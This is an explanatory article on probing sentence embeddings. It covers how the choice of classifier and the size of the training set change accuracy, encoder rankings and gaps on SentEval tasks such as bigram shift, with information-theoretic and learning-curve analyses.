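# How training-set size and classifier choice change the results of probing sentence embeddings

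## What a probe is and which choices the experimenter makes

A sentence embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers that represents a sentence. The model that produces it is called an encoder. In the 2010s, encoders were often recurrent networks trained to translate or to predict the next sentence; researchers now usually take embeddings from inside a large language model. Software can search, compare and cluster texts by their embeddings, but nobody can tell by looking at the numbers whether they encode verb tense or word order.

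Probing is a common way to test what information a sentence embedding contains. A researcher trains a small classifier, called the probe, to predict one property of a sentence from its embedding alone. If the probe does well on sentences outside its training data, the embedding must contain information related to that property. But the score also depends on the type of classifier and the number of labelled sentences used to train it. Researchers who make these choices differently can get different scores for the same encoder, and can even disagree about which of two encoders does better.

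### One experiment, step by step

One probing task is bigram shift (a bigram is a pair of neighbouring words). In *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) took sentences from a collection of books and swapped two neighbouring words at random in half of them, producing strings like "What you are doing out there?" The probe has to tell the altered sentences from the intact ones. It receives only the embedding, so it can succeed only if the embedding contains some information about word order.

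The experimenter divides the labelled sentences into training, development and test sets and runs them all through the encoder. The encoder is frozen, meaning its weights do not change. Otherwise it could learn to detect swaps during the experiment, and the score would no longer describe the original encoder. The probe then learns from the training vectors and their labels. The experimenter uses the development set to choose settings, such as when to stop training, and reports the probe's accuracy on the test set.

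Belinkov (2022), in *Probing Classifiers*, treats the encoder and the probe as separate functions and points out that the reported performance depends on both, and on the data behind each. The experimenter makes some choices before choosing a classifier. One is which layer to probe, since each layer of a language model produces its own vectors. *MoLEx* (2025) reports bigram-shift scores for every layer of RoBERTa-base, a language model from 2019, using a small neural network as the probe. The score is 50.00% at layer 0, which is chance level, and 85.25% at layer 11. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024) reports the best scores, or nearly the best, in a phase around the middle layers of Llama, OPT and Pythia, three families of larger models. The experimenter must also reduce the vectors of many words to one. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026),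 in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, keep the vector of the last token (a word or piece of a word), while *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) averages over all tokens.

### The SentEval probing suite

Bigram shift is one of ten probing tasks that Conneau and colleagues released in 2018. Researchers usually call the set SentEval, after the toolkit that distributes it. Each task has 100,000 sentences for training, 10,000 for development and 10,000 for testing, all between 5 and 28 words long. The last column below gives Conneau and colleagues' estimate of the highest score one could reasonably expect.

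| Task | What the probe must predict | Classes | Estimated ceiling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | Which of six length bands the sentence falls in | 6 | 100 |
| Word content | Which of 1,000 chosen words it contains | 1,000 | 100 |
| Tree depth | How many levels its grammatical tree has | 8 | 84.0 |
| Top constituents | The sequence of its largest phrases | 20 | 84.0 |
| Bigram shift | Whether two neighbouring words changed places | 2 | 98.0 |
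| Tense | Present or past, for the main verb | 2 | 85.0 |
| Subject number | Singular or plural subject | 2 | 88.0 |
| Object number | Singular or plural object | 2 | 86.5 |
| Semantic odd man out | Whether a random noun or verb replaced the original | 2 | 81.2 |
| Coordination inversion | Whether two joined clauses changed places | 2 | 85.0 |

Five of the ceilings are low because the labels for tree depth, top constituents, tense, subject number and object number came from the Stanford Parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence. One author checked 200 test sentences per task and found between 84% and 88% of the labels correct. A high score on these tasks is therefore not always a good sign. One encoder in the study had been trained to output parse trees from the same parser, and a probe on its embeddings reached 95.1% on subject number, well above the ceiling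 of 88.0%. Conneau and colleagues conclude that the encoder had learned to copy the parser's mistakes. Bigram shift avoids this problem because its label records whether words were swapped. The label is misleading only when a swap leaves an acceptable sentence, and the majority vote of crowd workers matched the label on 98.0% of a sample of 1,000.

The paper describes all its sets as balanced, with equally many sentences in each class. This is true of bigram shift, where a probe that always gives the same answer scores 50.0%. The tree depth set can only be approximately balanced, because always giving the same answer scores 17.9% there, while eight equal classes would give 12.5%.

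Conneau and colleagues chose large training sets because an embedding might encode a property in a non-linear form. Only a classifier with several layers and many parameters could read such a property, and that kind of classifier needs many examples. They note that an earlier study by Shi, Padhi and Knight used much smaller training sets and was therefore limited to a linear classifier. For an embedding of 4,096 numbers, a common width in language models, a linear classifier with two classes has 8,194 parameters to learn. Adding one layer of 100 hidden units raises that number to 409,902.

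Researchers still use the suite, but they don't agree on the probe. Cheng and colleagues keep the full 100,000 training sentences and train linear probes. The *Computational Lesions* experiments use a neural network with 128 hidden units on four of the tasks, translated into French and Chinese. *Know Yourself and Know Your Neighbour* (2026) uses a network with 100 hidden units and omits the bigram shift task, because its encoder relies on a parse of each sentence and half the sentences in that task are scrambled.

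### Four kinds of classifier

The SentEval toolkit came with two types of probe, logistic regression and the multilayer perceptron. In *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages*, Eger, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2020) added two other popular and simple classifiers, Naive Bayes and the random forest. In the formulas below, $h$ is the embedding, and softmax turns a set of totals into probabilities.

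Logistic regression (LR) computes $\mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b)$ from an embedding $h$. It takes a weighted sum of the embedding's dimensions for each class, with separate weights per class, and picks the class with the highest total. With two classes, the boundary between them is flat, so LR can detect a property only to the extent that a flat boundary separates embeddings with the property from those without it.

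A multilayer perceptron (MLP) computes a layer of intermediate values, each a weighted sum passed through a simple non-linear function $\sigma$, and then applies logistic regression to them. Without the constant terms, the formula is $\mathrm{softmax}(W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h))$. The extra layer lets the MLP use combinations of dimensions, for instance when one dimension indicates a swap only if another is low.

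Naive Bayes (NB) estimates how each dimension's values are distributed within each class, then combines the dimensions as if they were independent once the class is known. Training takes little more than computing averages, but the classifier misses any pattern that appears only when two dimensions are considered together.

A random forest (RF) classifies sentences by a vote among many decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the training data. Each tree tests one dimension of the embedding at a time (for example, whether dimension 212 is above 0.3), so it needs many tests to capture a pattern spread thinly over hundreds of dimensions.

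Classifier families differ in how many labels they need, and most also have settings that the experimenter must choose. Of the classifiers Eger and colleagues used, only Naive Bayes had nothing to tune. They tried hidden layers of 50, 100 and 200 units for the MLP and several maximum tree depths for the random forest, and they chose the strength of the penalty on large weights for LR.

### Accuracy, ranking and gap

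People take three results from a probing experiment: an absolute accuracy, a ranking of encoders, and a gap between an encoder and some baseline. Changing the probe affects each one differently. Conneau and colleagues' bigram-shift results illustrate this for one recurrent architecture, trained in different ways or left untrained.

| How the encoder was trained | Accuracy with MLP (%) | Accuracy with LR (%) |
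|---|---|---|
| Not at all (random weights) | 70.6 | 70.3 |
| To reproduce its input | 71.9 | 69.5 |
| To translate English into French | 73.7 | 71.2 |

An accuracy of 73.7% is 23.7 points above guessing. An MLP gets 50.8% from a plain average of word vectors, because averaging discards word order. A Naive Bayes classifier that sees the actual word pairs instead of an embedding gets 63.8%, and people get 98.0%. The untrained encoder gets 70.6%, so learning to translate added only 3.1 points. That encoder passes ready-made word vectors through random weights, which is enough to preserve a good deal of word order.

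When logistic regression replaces the MLP, the translation encoder loses only 2.5 points, but its lead over the untrained encoder shrinks from 3.1 points to 0.9. The encoder trained to reproduce its input drops from second place to last. A reader could conclude from the right-hand column that this kind of training damages word order, but from the middle column that it helps. These differences are small, and some may be due to chance. Conneau and colleagues stress how close the two sets of results are overall, and Belinkov notes that several studies found much the same ranking with simple and complex probes, while calling that evidence somewhat anecdotal.

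Which output matters depends on the question. Someone choosing between two encoders needs the ranking, which doesn't change if a probe lowers every encoder's score by five points. Someone who wants to know whether training taught the encoder anything about word order needs the gap over an untrained encoder, which can be so small that the choice of probe determines the answer. None of the three outputs shows that the encoder uses the property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says that a high score establishes that the information is present, but that later layers of the model may never use it.

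### Two ways to go wrong

A low score can mean that the embedding lacks the information or that the probe failed to find it. Failure of the probe becomes likely when there are few labels. Suppose a researcher probes for word order with 2,000 labelled sentences and embeddings of 4,096 numbers. Logistic regression then has more weights than sentences, and there will almost always be many boundaries that fit every training label. Most of these boundaries have little to do with word order, and the researcher can't tell from the training data which one does. The probe can therefore do poorly on the test set even if a good boundary exists.

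A probe can also score poorly despite a large training set. In the *MoLEx* results for RoBERTa-base, the probe on layer 3 has 0.16% accuracy on the word-content task, about what guessing among 1,000 words would give. A linear probe on averaged word vectors gets 91.6% on the same task. The 0.16% score alone doesn't show whether that layer's sentence vector has lost nearly all information about individual words or the probe failed to extract that information. The low score could come from the probe because 100,000 sentences shared among 1,000 classes leave only about 100 for each, and because the MoLEx probe was an MLP, which Conneau and colleagues had found consistently worse than logistic regression on this one task.

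A high score can overstate how well an encoder has organised information about a sentence. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, observe that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task, as long as the encoding loses no information. For example, suppose an encoder writes out the letters of the sentence as numbers and does nothing else. A big enough network with enough labelled examples could learn English word order from those numbers and then detect swaps very well, but the score would reflect what the probe had learned. A probe can also get part of its score by memorisation.

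Conneau and colleagues call for plentiful labels and a classifier able to use them, but Hewitt and Liang give a reason to distrust that combination. Eger and colleagues present both positions and add that there is no ground truth about what an embedding contains against which to check a probe. Researchers studying languages with few labelled sentences and no good parser have only partial control over training-set size and classifier choice.

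### Data for the probe and data for the encoder

Researchers often fine-tune an encoder, meaning that they train it further on a practical task, before probing it. "Data size" can therefore also refer to the amount of fine-tuning data, rather than the size of the probe's training set. Mehrafarin, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2022) varied the amount of fine-tuning data in *On the Importance of Data Size in Probing Fine-tuned Models*. They fine-tuned BERT-base, a language model from 2018, on several tasks, using either all the available examples or a subset of 7,000, 2,500 or 1,000. Then they froze each version and trained the same kind of linear probe on it.

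Before fine-tuning, the probe scored 83.23% on bigram shift at the encoder's top layer. One of the fine-tuning tasks was to judge whether two questions mean the same thing. Fine-tuning on all 364,000 question pairs lowered the probe's score by 29.12 points, to little better than guessing, while fine-tuning on 1,000 pairs lowered it by 3.00 points. The number of updates to the encoder's weights seems to explain most of this difference. When Mehrafarin and colleagues updated the encoder as many times on 7,000 pairs as on the full set, the two probe scores were within 0.1 points of each other.

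Fine-tuning changed the embeddings in that experiment, so the fall from 83% to 54% means that the encoder's top layer lost word-order information, or at least stopped storing it in a form that a linear probe can read. When a researcher varies the probe's training size instead, the embeddings stay the same and only the probe's chance to learn from them changes, so the same fall after a cut in the number of labels would not be evidence about the encoder.

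## Choosing between a linear and a non-linear probe

An experimenter has to decide early whether to use a linear probe, such as logistic regression, or one that can use non-linear patterns, such as an MLP. Researchers have disagreed since 2016 about which gives the better measurement, partly because they want to make different claims. A linear probe suits the claim that an encoder makes word order easy to read, and it usually needs fewer labels than the non-linear probe suited to the claim that the encoder keeps word order in some form.

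A non-linear probe can find information in an embedding that a linear probe misses. Suppose an embedding consists of two numbers, each equally likely to be positive or negative. Their signs agree in intact sentences and differ in sentences with a swapped pair of words. Neither number alone helps predict whether a sentence is intact. Logistic regression trained on plenty of these sentences gives each one a probability of about one half of being intact, while a small MLP can learn to classify them all correctly.

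### Linear probes and ease of reading

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained a linear classifier (the probe) at each layer of image-recognition networks to predict the image's class from that layer's values. In one of these networks, ResNet-50, the probe's error fell from 99% on the raw input to 31% after the last block of layers.

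Alain and Bengio attribute that fall to the network rearranging information into a form that a linear classifier can use, because its own final layer is a linear classifier. Later layers can't contain more information about the image than the input does. Each layer computes its values from earlier ones, and the data-processing inequality, a standard result of information theory, implies that computing on data can't add information about anything. To illustrate how much the form of information matters, Alain and Bengio show a photograph of a lion beside a hex dump, which prints the same kind of data as rows of digits. The dump contains more information, but only the photograph would let a person recognize the danger quickly. By this standard, the two-number embedding above doesn't offer word order in a convenient form, so logistic regression's failure to detect it is the correct result.

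Alain and Bengio also had a practical reason for using linear probes. Training a linear classifier in the usual way is a convex problem, so the optimizer can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. Training a probe with several layers is generally not convex, and they thought it premature to use one.

Linear probes still need a fair number of labels. Alain and Bengio warn that a probe with too many features can overfit, and that its measurements would be meaningless if it could fit even random labels. For one layer of Inception v3, an image network, they kept a random 1,000 of the 426,320 features. On this view, a probe needs enough labels relative to the number of dimensions, so a researcher with few labels can also shorten the embedding.

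### Non-linear probes and hidden storage

Conneau and colleagues worried that they would wrongly declare a property absent if their probe was too simple to detect it, so they reported MLP results in their main table and put logistic regression in the appendix. For each task, they tuned the MLP's hidden layer, its penalty on large weights and its dropout rate (the share of hidden units switched off at random during training).

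An embedding may contain information that a probe fails to recover. Conneau and colleagues probed an encoder trained to reproduce its input, which it could hardly do without keeping track of the words. The word-content probe reached only 17.5% on its embeddings, compared with 88.8% on those from the same architecture with random weights. They suggest that the trained encoder stores the words in a complex way. If so, an MLP with a single hidden layer wasn't enough to recover them, since it did consistently worse than logistic regression on this task.

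Comparing an MLP with logistic regression to test whether a property is stored linearly requires many labelled examples. A tie is evidence of linear storage only if the MLP had enough examples to find a non-linear pattern. With a few hundred labels, the two could tie because neither has learned much.

### The best available probe and mutual information

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the preference for simple probes. In their view, the purpose of probing is to estimate mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the embedding $R$ reduces uncertainty about the property $Y$:

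$$I(Y;R) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid R)$$

$H(Y)$ is the uncertainty before anyone looks at the embedding, which is 1 bit for two equally common classes. $H(Y \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can compute that second term directly, because it depends on the true probability of each label given each embedding. A probe supplies its own probabilities $q$ in place of the true ones $p$, and its expected loss on new sentences, the cross-entropy, is

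$$H_q(Y \mid R) = H(Y \mid R) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)\big]$$

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is never negative. So $H(Y) - H_q(Y \mid R)$ is at most the mutual information, and a better probe brings the two closer. Suppose $H(Y)$ is 1 bit for the bigram shift task, and the loss is 0.80 bits for logistic regression and 0.70 for an MLP. The linear probe then shows that the embedding holds at least 0.20 bits about word order, but the MLP shows that it holds at least 0.30, so the linear result adds nothing to an estimate of the amount.

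Pimentel and colleagues recommend the probe that performs best, although they put this argument under the heading "Bigger Probes are Better". With few labels, the best probe could well be logistic regression. On their view, more labels are always preferable because too few leave the bound loose, and there is no set number at which to stop.

The same theory has the awkward consequence that, if no two sentences share an embedding, the embedding $R$ holds exactly as much information about any property $Y$ as the sentence $S$ does. The encoder computes $R$ from $S$, so the data-processing inequality gives $I(Y;S) \ge I(Y;R)$. Since each embedding comes from only one sentence, one could in principle also compute $S$ from $R$, so the same inequality gives $I(Y;R) \ge I(Y;S)$.

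Pimentel and colleagues prove that the sequence of word vectors BERT produces holds as much information about any linguistic property as the sentence itself, ignoring the limited precision of computer arithmetic. The same reasoning applies to any sentence embedding that never gives two sentences the same vector. An untrained encoder may well meet this condition. If it does, it holds exactly as much information about word order as an encoder trained to translate, and a perfect probe would be equally accurate on both. Averaged word vectors don't meet the condition, because they discard word order.

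Pimentel and colleagues accept the consequence that perfect probes would let us learn about language but nothing about the encoder. They suggest that researchers study ease of extraction instead, although they don't define it.

Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues show how far real probes are from perfect. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one vector regardless of context, on predicting parts of speech in eleven languages. In theory, BERT's vector for a word can't hold less information than the fastText vector, because one could recover the word from it. But in six of the languages, the estimated information was lower for BERT. In Turkish, 0.36 bits of uncertainty about the part of speech remained with BERT and 0.23 with fastText, even though the researchers had trained 50 probes for each estimate and kept the best. They attribute the lower estimates for BERT to the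 finite training sets.

In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) concede that the earlier analysis described only the limit of unlimited data. They propose measuring how much the embedding improves the predictions of a learner that has seen $N$ labelled examples. This quantity starts at zero, because the learner doesn't yet know how the embedding and the property are related. It can also turn negative, as it did when learners given BERT's high-dimensional vectors and very few labels overfitted and did worse than a learner that ignored the vectors.

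The data-processing inequality does have a practical use, which is to set a ceiling on a probe's score. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) takes the best prediction from the full input as this ceiling and the best prediction from a few simple inputs as a floor. In one experiment, Garg probed a small network for a statistical quantity, then changed the kind of data the network received. The probe's $R^2$ (the share of variance it explains) fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the new data contained less information about the quantity, not because the representation was worse. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, and the probe covered 78% of the distance from floor to ceiling before the change and 82% after.

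### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) makes the classifier family part of the definition of information, so how much information a message offers depends on what its reader can compute. The paper gives the example of an intercepted message in code, which has high mutual information with the sender's plans but is useless to a reader who can't decrypt it.

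Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of classifiers that the reader may use, for instance all logistic regressions on the embedding. Xu and colleagues define the remaining uncertainty as the lowest expected loss that any classifier $f$ in this set can reach:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[R](Y)\big]$$

V-information is the improvement over the best that the same family can do without the embedding, written $\varnothing$:

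$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R)$$

$\mathcal{V}$-information equals ordinary mutual information when $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function. The two-number embedding has 1 bit of mutual information with word order. Its $\mathcal{V}$-information about word order is also 1 bit for a suitable family of MLPs, but 0 bits for logistic regression. All of these values are correct, so the claim that "the embedding contains word order" is incomplete unless the family is specified. The data-processing inequality does not hold for $\mathcal{V}$-information, because processing can make information usable, as decrypting a message does. An encoder can make the information in a sentence more usable in the same way, so it again makes sense to ask which of two encoders does so better.

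An MLP with enough hidden units can imitate logistic regression, so its V-information can't be lower. If an MLP scores clearly below logistic regression on the same embeddings, training probably didn't find the best function available to the MLP, because labels were scarce or the settings were poor.

V-information is defined for the whole population of sentences, and an experimenter has to estimate it from $N$ labelled ones. Xu and colleagues prove that, if log-probabilities stay between $-B$ and $B$, then with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$

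$$\big|I_{\mathcal{V}} - \hat{I}_{\mathcal{V}}\big| \le 4\,\mathfrak{R}_N(\mathcal{G}_{\mathcal{V}}) + 2B\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

Here $\hat{I}_{\mathcal{V}}$ is the estimate, and $\mathcal{G}_{\mathcal{V}}$ is the set of log-probability functions that the family can produce. The Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak{R}_N$ measures how well those functions can fit noise on $N$ examples. It is larger for richer families, so they need more labels for the same guarantee. The complexity typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, as the other term does, so halving the bound takes about four times as many labels. Because this is a worst-case bound, it shows the direction of the effect but is a poor guide to how many sentences to label.

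### The same encoders with both probes

Conneau and colleagues' two sets of results show how much the choice can matter even with 100,000 training labels. The table gives the change in accuracy when BiLSTM-max, a recurrent architecture, goes from random weights to weights trained on English–French translation. It leaves out word content because they report only logistic regression results for that task.

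| Task | Gain with MLP (points) | Gain with LR (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | +6.8 | +13.1 |
| Tree depth | +5.5 | +2.6 |
| Top constituents | +10.1 | +11.7 |
| Bigram shift | +3.1 | +0.9 |
| Tense | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Subject number | +4.5 | +3.5 |
| Object number | +7.2 | +4.6 |
| Semantic odd man out | −0.1 | −3.1 |
| Coordination inversion | +7.1 | +2.7 |

With 10,000 test sentences, sampling variation can move the difference between two accuracies near 70% by a little over a point, so the change of sign on tense is not worth interpreting. The result for coordination inversion is too large to dismiss that way. With translation training, the MLP's accuracy rises from 68.3% to 75.4%, while logistic regression's rises from 69.1% to 71.8%, less than half the gain. The gain is also smaller with logistic regression in the other two architectures that Conneau and colleagues tested,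 falling from 6.9 points to 1.6 in one and from 12.4 to 9.0 in the other.

A linear probe can make training the encoder look more or less useful, depending on the task. On sentence length, the gain from training is nearly twice as large with logistic regression as with the MLP, because logistic regression scores much lower than the MLP on the untrained encoder (66.2% against 73.3%) and almost as high on the trained one.

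On semantic odd man out, the task with the replaced noun or verb, both probes score about 73% on the untrained encoder. After translation training, the MLP still scores 73.2%, but logistic regression drops to 69.9%. A researcher who used only the MLP would conclude that training made no difference, while one who used only logistic regression would conclude that it did harm. Both conclusions can be right in Xu and colleagues' terms, since the information seems to have become less usable for a linear probe while staying just as usable for an MLP.

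The choice of probe can also change which encoder scores higher. On sentence length, an MLP gets nearly the same result from averaged word vectors (66.6%) as from a BiLSTM-max encoder trained to predict the next sentence, the SkipThought method (66.0%). With logistic regression, the averaged vectors fall to 54.8% and the SkipThought encoder to 59.6%. The averaged vectors may fall further because an average over many words tends to lie closer to the centre of the space than an average over few. Distance from the centre is a non-linear function of the coordinates, so an MLP can approximate it but a linear probe can't.

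Conneau and colleagues infer that a linear probe can extract most linguistic properties, since the two probes' accuracies are close overall. For the translation encoder, the MLP's advantage exceeds 3 points on only three tasks: tree depth (6.0), coordination inversion (3.6) and semantic odd man out (3.3). They say these tasks arguably require the most nuanced linguistic knowledge. Their conclusion fits the accuracies better than it fits the gains from training, which are often only a few points themselves.

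### Comparisons on newer language models

Most recent comparisons use the internal vectors of large language models, and many predict a property of a word or an answer, not of a sentence. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) probed 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1, in six languages. It trained a linear probe and an MLP with 64 hidden units to predict a word's dictionary form (*walk* for *walked*) and its grammatical form, such as past tense or plural. For grammatical form in English, the linear probe's accuracy stayed between about 0.9 and 1.0 at every layer, and the MLP followed the same pattern. For dictionary form, the MLP was slightly more accurate at most depths, but the linear probe had higher selectivity, which suggests that part of the MLP's advantage came from memorisation.

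*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports a similarly small difference for probes that separate true from false medical statements. Replacing the linear probe with an MLP raised the average AUROC across four models and four styles of writing from 0.741 to 0.763. AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. The gain was large enough for the confidence intervals not to overlap in only one of the 16 combinations of model and style.

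An MLP can also do much worse than a linear probe. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) compares probes for detecting made-up answers in English, Hindi and Hinglish, a mixture of the two. Across 18 comparisons on three models, the MLP was ahead in ten and behind in eight. Its biggest gain was 0.030 AUROC, while its biggest loss was 0.194, on Hinglish text with the model Mistral, where it scored 0.699 and the linear probe scored 0.893. The linear probe's score shows that the information was there in a simple form, so the MLP must have failed to learn it. A researcher who had trained only the MLP could easily have attributed the low score to Mistral.

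An MLP is more useful for checking a low linear score. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) tests whether the text embeddings of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, contain spatial relations between objects. At the last layer, the linear probe scored only 0.066 on the paper's own scale, and an MLP raised this to 0.086. Logistic regression scored 0.359 on simple vectors that record which words occur in the caption. The paper concludes that the final embedding has lost the relation, rather than encoding it non-linearly. On the simple word vectors, though, the MLP scored only 0.218, so here too the more flexible probe sometimes did worse.

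Researchers still disagree about which probe to use by default. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) uses linear probes because a non-linear probe might solve the task by itself. In its preliminary tests, non-linear probes raised accuracy, but the ranking of the models and the rise and fall across layers stayed the same. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses an MLP with one hidden layer of 50 units as a compromise. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes the preference for simple probes as disputed and distinguishes information content from ease of extraction.

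In *Anticipating Errors Before Generation*, Kavuri, Elenjical and Varma (2026) compared a linear probe with an MLP of 128 hidden units at two very different training sizes. They probed six language models for the misconception behind a wrong answer to a school mathematics question, using 565 labelled answers in 23 classes and training on four fifths of them at a time. The MLP beat the linear probe in only one of 12 comparisons. On another task, predicting which mathematical concept a question requires, they had 15,384 labelled examples in 25 classes. There the MLP won all 12 comparisons, by 0.007 to 0.032 in macro-F1, a score that gives each class equal weight.

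Kavuri and colleagues conclude that information about both concepts and misconceptions is largely accessible to a linear probe. The small margins support this for the concepts. The misconception task, however, has only about 450 training labels across 23 classes, or fewer than 20 per class on average, so an MLP could miss a non-linear pattern. The contrast between the two tasks is consistent with MLPs needing more labels to show an advantage, but it doesn't establish this, because the tasks differ in more than training size. The larger set also has fewer independent examples than total examples, because they come from 3,846 questions and the four wrong answers to each question share a label. Isolating the effect of label count requires keeping the task and embeddings fixed and changing only the number of labels.

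## How each classifier family learns as labels are added

A learning curve plots a probe's score against its training-set size. Its shape depends on the classifier family's limit, which is the score the family would reach on the same embeddings with unlimited labels, and on how many labels the family needs to get close to that limit. Two families' curves can cross because the one with the lower limit may need fewer labels to approach it, and so score higher while labels are scarce.

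### What each family estimates

The table shows how many parameters each classifier family estimates for a two-class task, such as bigram shift, on a 4,096-dimensional embedding.

| Classifier | What it estimates | How many numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | One weight per dimension and an intercept | About 4,100 |
| MLP with 200 hidden units | A weight from every dimension to every hidden unit, then weights from the hidden units to the classes | About 820,000 |
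| Gaussian Naive Bayes | The mean and variance of every dimension within each class | About 16,400 |
| Random forest | A dimension and a threshold for every split | Grows with training size |

The figure for logistic regression is half the 8,194 given earlier for the version with separate weights for each class, because with two classes only the difference between the two sets of weights affects the prediction.

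These parameter counts are a poor guide to how many labels a probe needs. Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, describe it as folk wisdom that the number of examples should be roughly proportional to the number of free parameters. Naive Bayes usually gets close to its limit with far fewer labels than logistic regression, despite having four times as many parameters, because it estimates each one separately. A few hundred intact sentences give a decent estimate of that class's average on dimension 212, whether the embedding has 300 dimensions or 4,096. Logistic regression has to fit its weights together, because the best weight for dimension 212 depends on the weights of all the dimensions correlated with it.

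An MLP has to learn both which combinations of dimensions to compute in its hidden units and how to weigh them. Dropout, early stopping and a penalty on large weights limit how freely it can fit the labels, so it doesn't need 200 times as many as logistic regression. Its scores still tend to improve slowly at first, and it only overtakes logistic regression if the embedding stores part of the property non-linearly. The early part of its curve is noisy because training starts from random weights, so two runs on the same labels can give different scores.

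### Naive Bayes and correlated dimensions

Naive Bayes adds up the evidence from each dimension. For an embedding $h$ with dimensions $h_1, \dots, h_D$, it predicts "intact" when this sum is positive:

$$\log\frac{p(\text{intact})}{p(\text{swapped})} + \sum_{j=1}^{D} \log\frac{p(h_j \mid \text{intact})}{p(h_j \mid \text{swapped})}$$

Naive Bayes sums the evidence from each dimension, which is correct if the dimensions are independent within each class. If they are correlated, it counts the same evidence more than once. Suppose two independent dimensions are equally informative, and each alone allows 84% accuracy. Logistic regression can reach 92% by weighting them equally. If we add eight exact copies of the first dimension, logistic regression can still reach 92%, but Naive Bayes gives the first dimension nine times the influence of the second, and its accuracy approaches only 86.5% as labels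 are added.

Naive Bayes can also ignore a useful dimension. Suppose dimension 1 is +1 for intact sentences and −1 for swapped ones, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 2, and dimension 2 contains only that same noise. Subtracting dimension 2 from dimension 1 gives the answer every time, so logistic regression can reach 100%. Dimension 2 has the same distribution in both classes, so Naive Bayes ignores it and cannot exceed 69%. More labels wouldn't help, because the error comes from the independence assumption and not from poor estimates of the means and variances.

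Some sentence embeddings have correlated dimensions by construction. For example, one encoder in Eger and colleagues' 2020 experiments joins the average, minimum and maximum of each word-vector dimension over the sentence, and those three numbers tend to rise and fall together. Naive Bayes agreed least with the other classifier families in those experiments.

### When Naive Bayes and logistic regression cross

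Ng and Jordan proved that Naive Bayes can get close to its limit with a number of examples proportional to $\log D$, while logistic regression may need a number proportional to $D$. In their version of Naive Bayes, both classes share one variance per dimension, so the boundary is flat. The idealised logistic regression they analysed finds the best flat boundary given unlimited data, so this version of Naive Bayes can't have a higher limit. The version in the table above has a separate variance for each class and a curved boundary, so it could have a higher limit than logistic regression if a property mainly affects how widely the values spread.

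The logarithm comes from estimating the parameters separately. In the simplest case, every dimension is either 0 or 1, and Naive Bayes estimates $2D$ probabilities, one per dimension and class. With $m$ labelled sentences in each class, the chance that a given estimate is off by more than $\epsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2\epsilon^2 m}$. The chance that any of them is off by that much is at most $2D$ times as large. To keep it below $\delta$, it is enough that

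$$m \ge \frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{4D}{\delta}$$

For a 95% chance that every estimate is within 0.05 of the true value, this gives 2,017 sentences per class at 300 dimensions and 2,540 at 4,096. The requirement rises by only 26%, although the embedding is almost 14 times as long.

Accurate estimates don't guarantee accurate predictions, because Naive Bayes sums $D$ terms and their small errors can accumulate. Ng and Jordan therefore need further conditions. For example, it is sufficient that a fixed share of the dimensions differ between the classes and that the dimensions are not too strongly dependent within a class. A probing task can easily break these conditions. If only 20 of 4,096 dimensions reflect word order, the other 4,076 add only estimation error.

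Ng and Jordan tested the prediction on 15 small public datasets, averaging over 1,000 random splits of each. Naive Bayes typically did better with few training examples, and logistic regression caught up or overtook it as the training set grew. Xue and Titterington (2008), in *Comment on "On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers"*, counted six datasets on which logistic regression's expected advantage never appeared, mainly because there was too little data. They repeated the experiments on the eight datasets with continuous features and saw a similar pattern, but none of these had more than 60 features.

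Xue and Titterington doubt that the result extends to other classifiers that, like Naive Bayes, model how the features are distributed in each class. They tried linear discriminant analysis, which models the correlations between features that Naive Bayes ignores. It did worse than Naive Bayes with few examples and better with many, where it roughly matched logistic regression. Naive Bayes therefore seems to have a low performance limit because it ignores correlations. But modelling them in a 4,096-dimensional embedding requires estimating about 8.4 million variances and covariances.

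Probing experiments may also not show the same crossing because they usually choose the boundary differently. When several linear boundaries separated the training examples perfectly, Ng and Jordan chose one at random. Researchers who use logistic regression as a probe usually penalise large weights, which tends to select a better boundary when there are few labels.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, studied the same question on frozen features from pretrained models. Ng and Jordan had assumed that logistic regression directly minimises the number of errors. Zheng and Wu's team extended the proof to the loss it does minimise, and to more than two classes. The rates stayed the same, at $\log D$ for naive Bayes and $D$ for logistic regression. Their bound for logistic regression gets worse as the number of classes grows, which matters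 for a task like word content, which has 1,000 classes.

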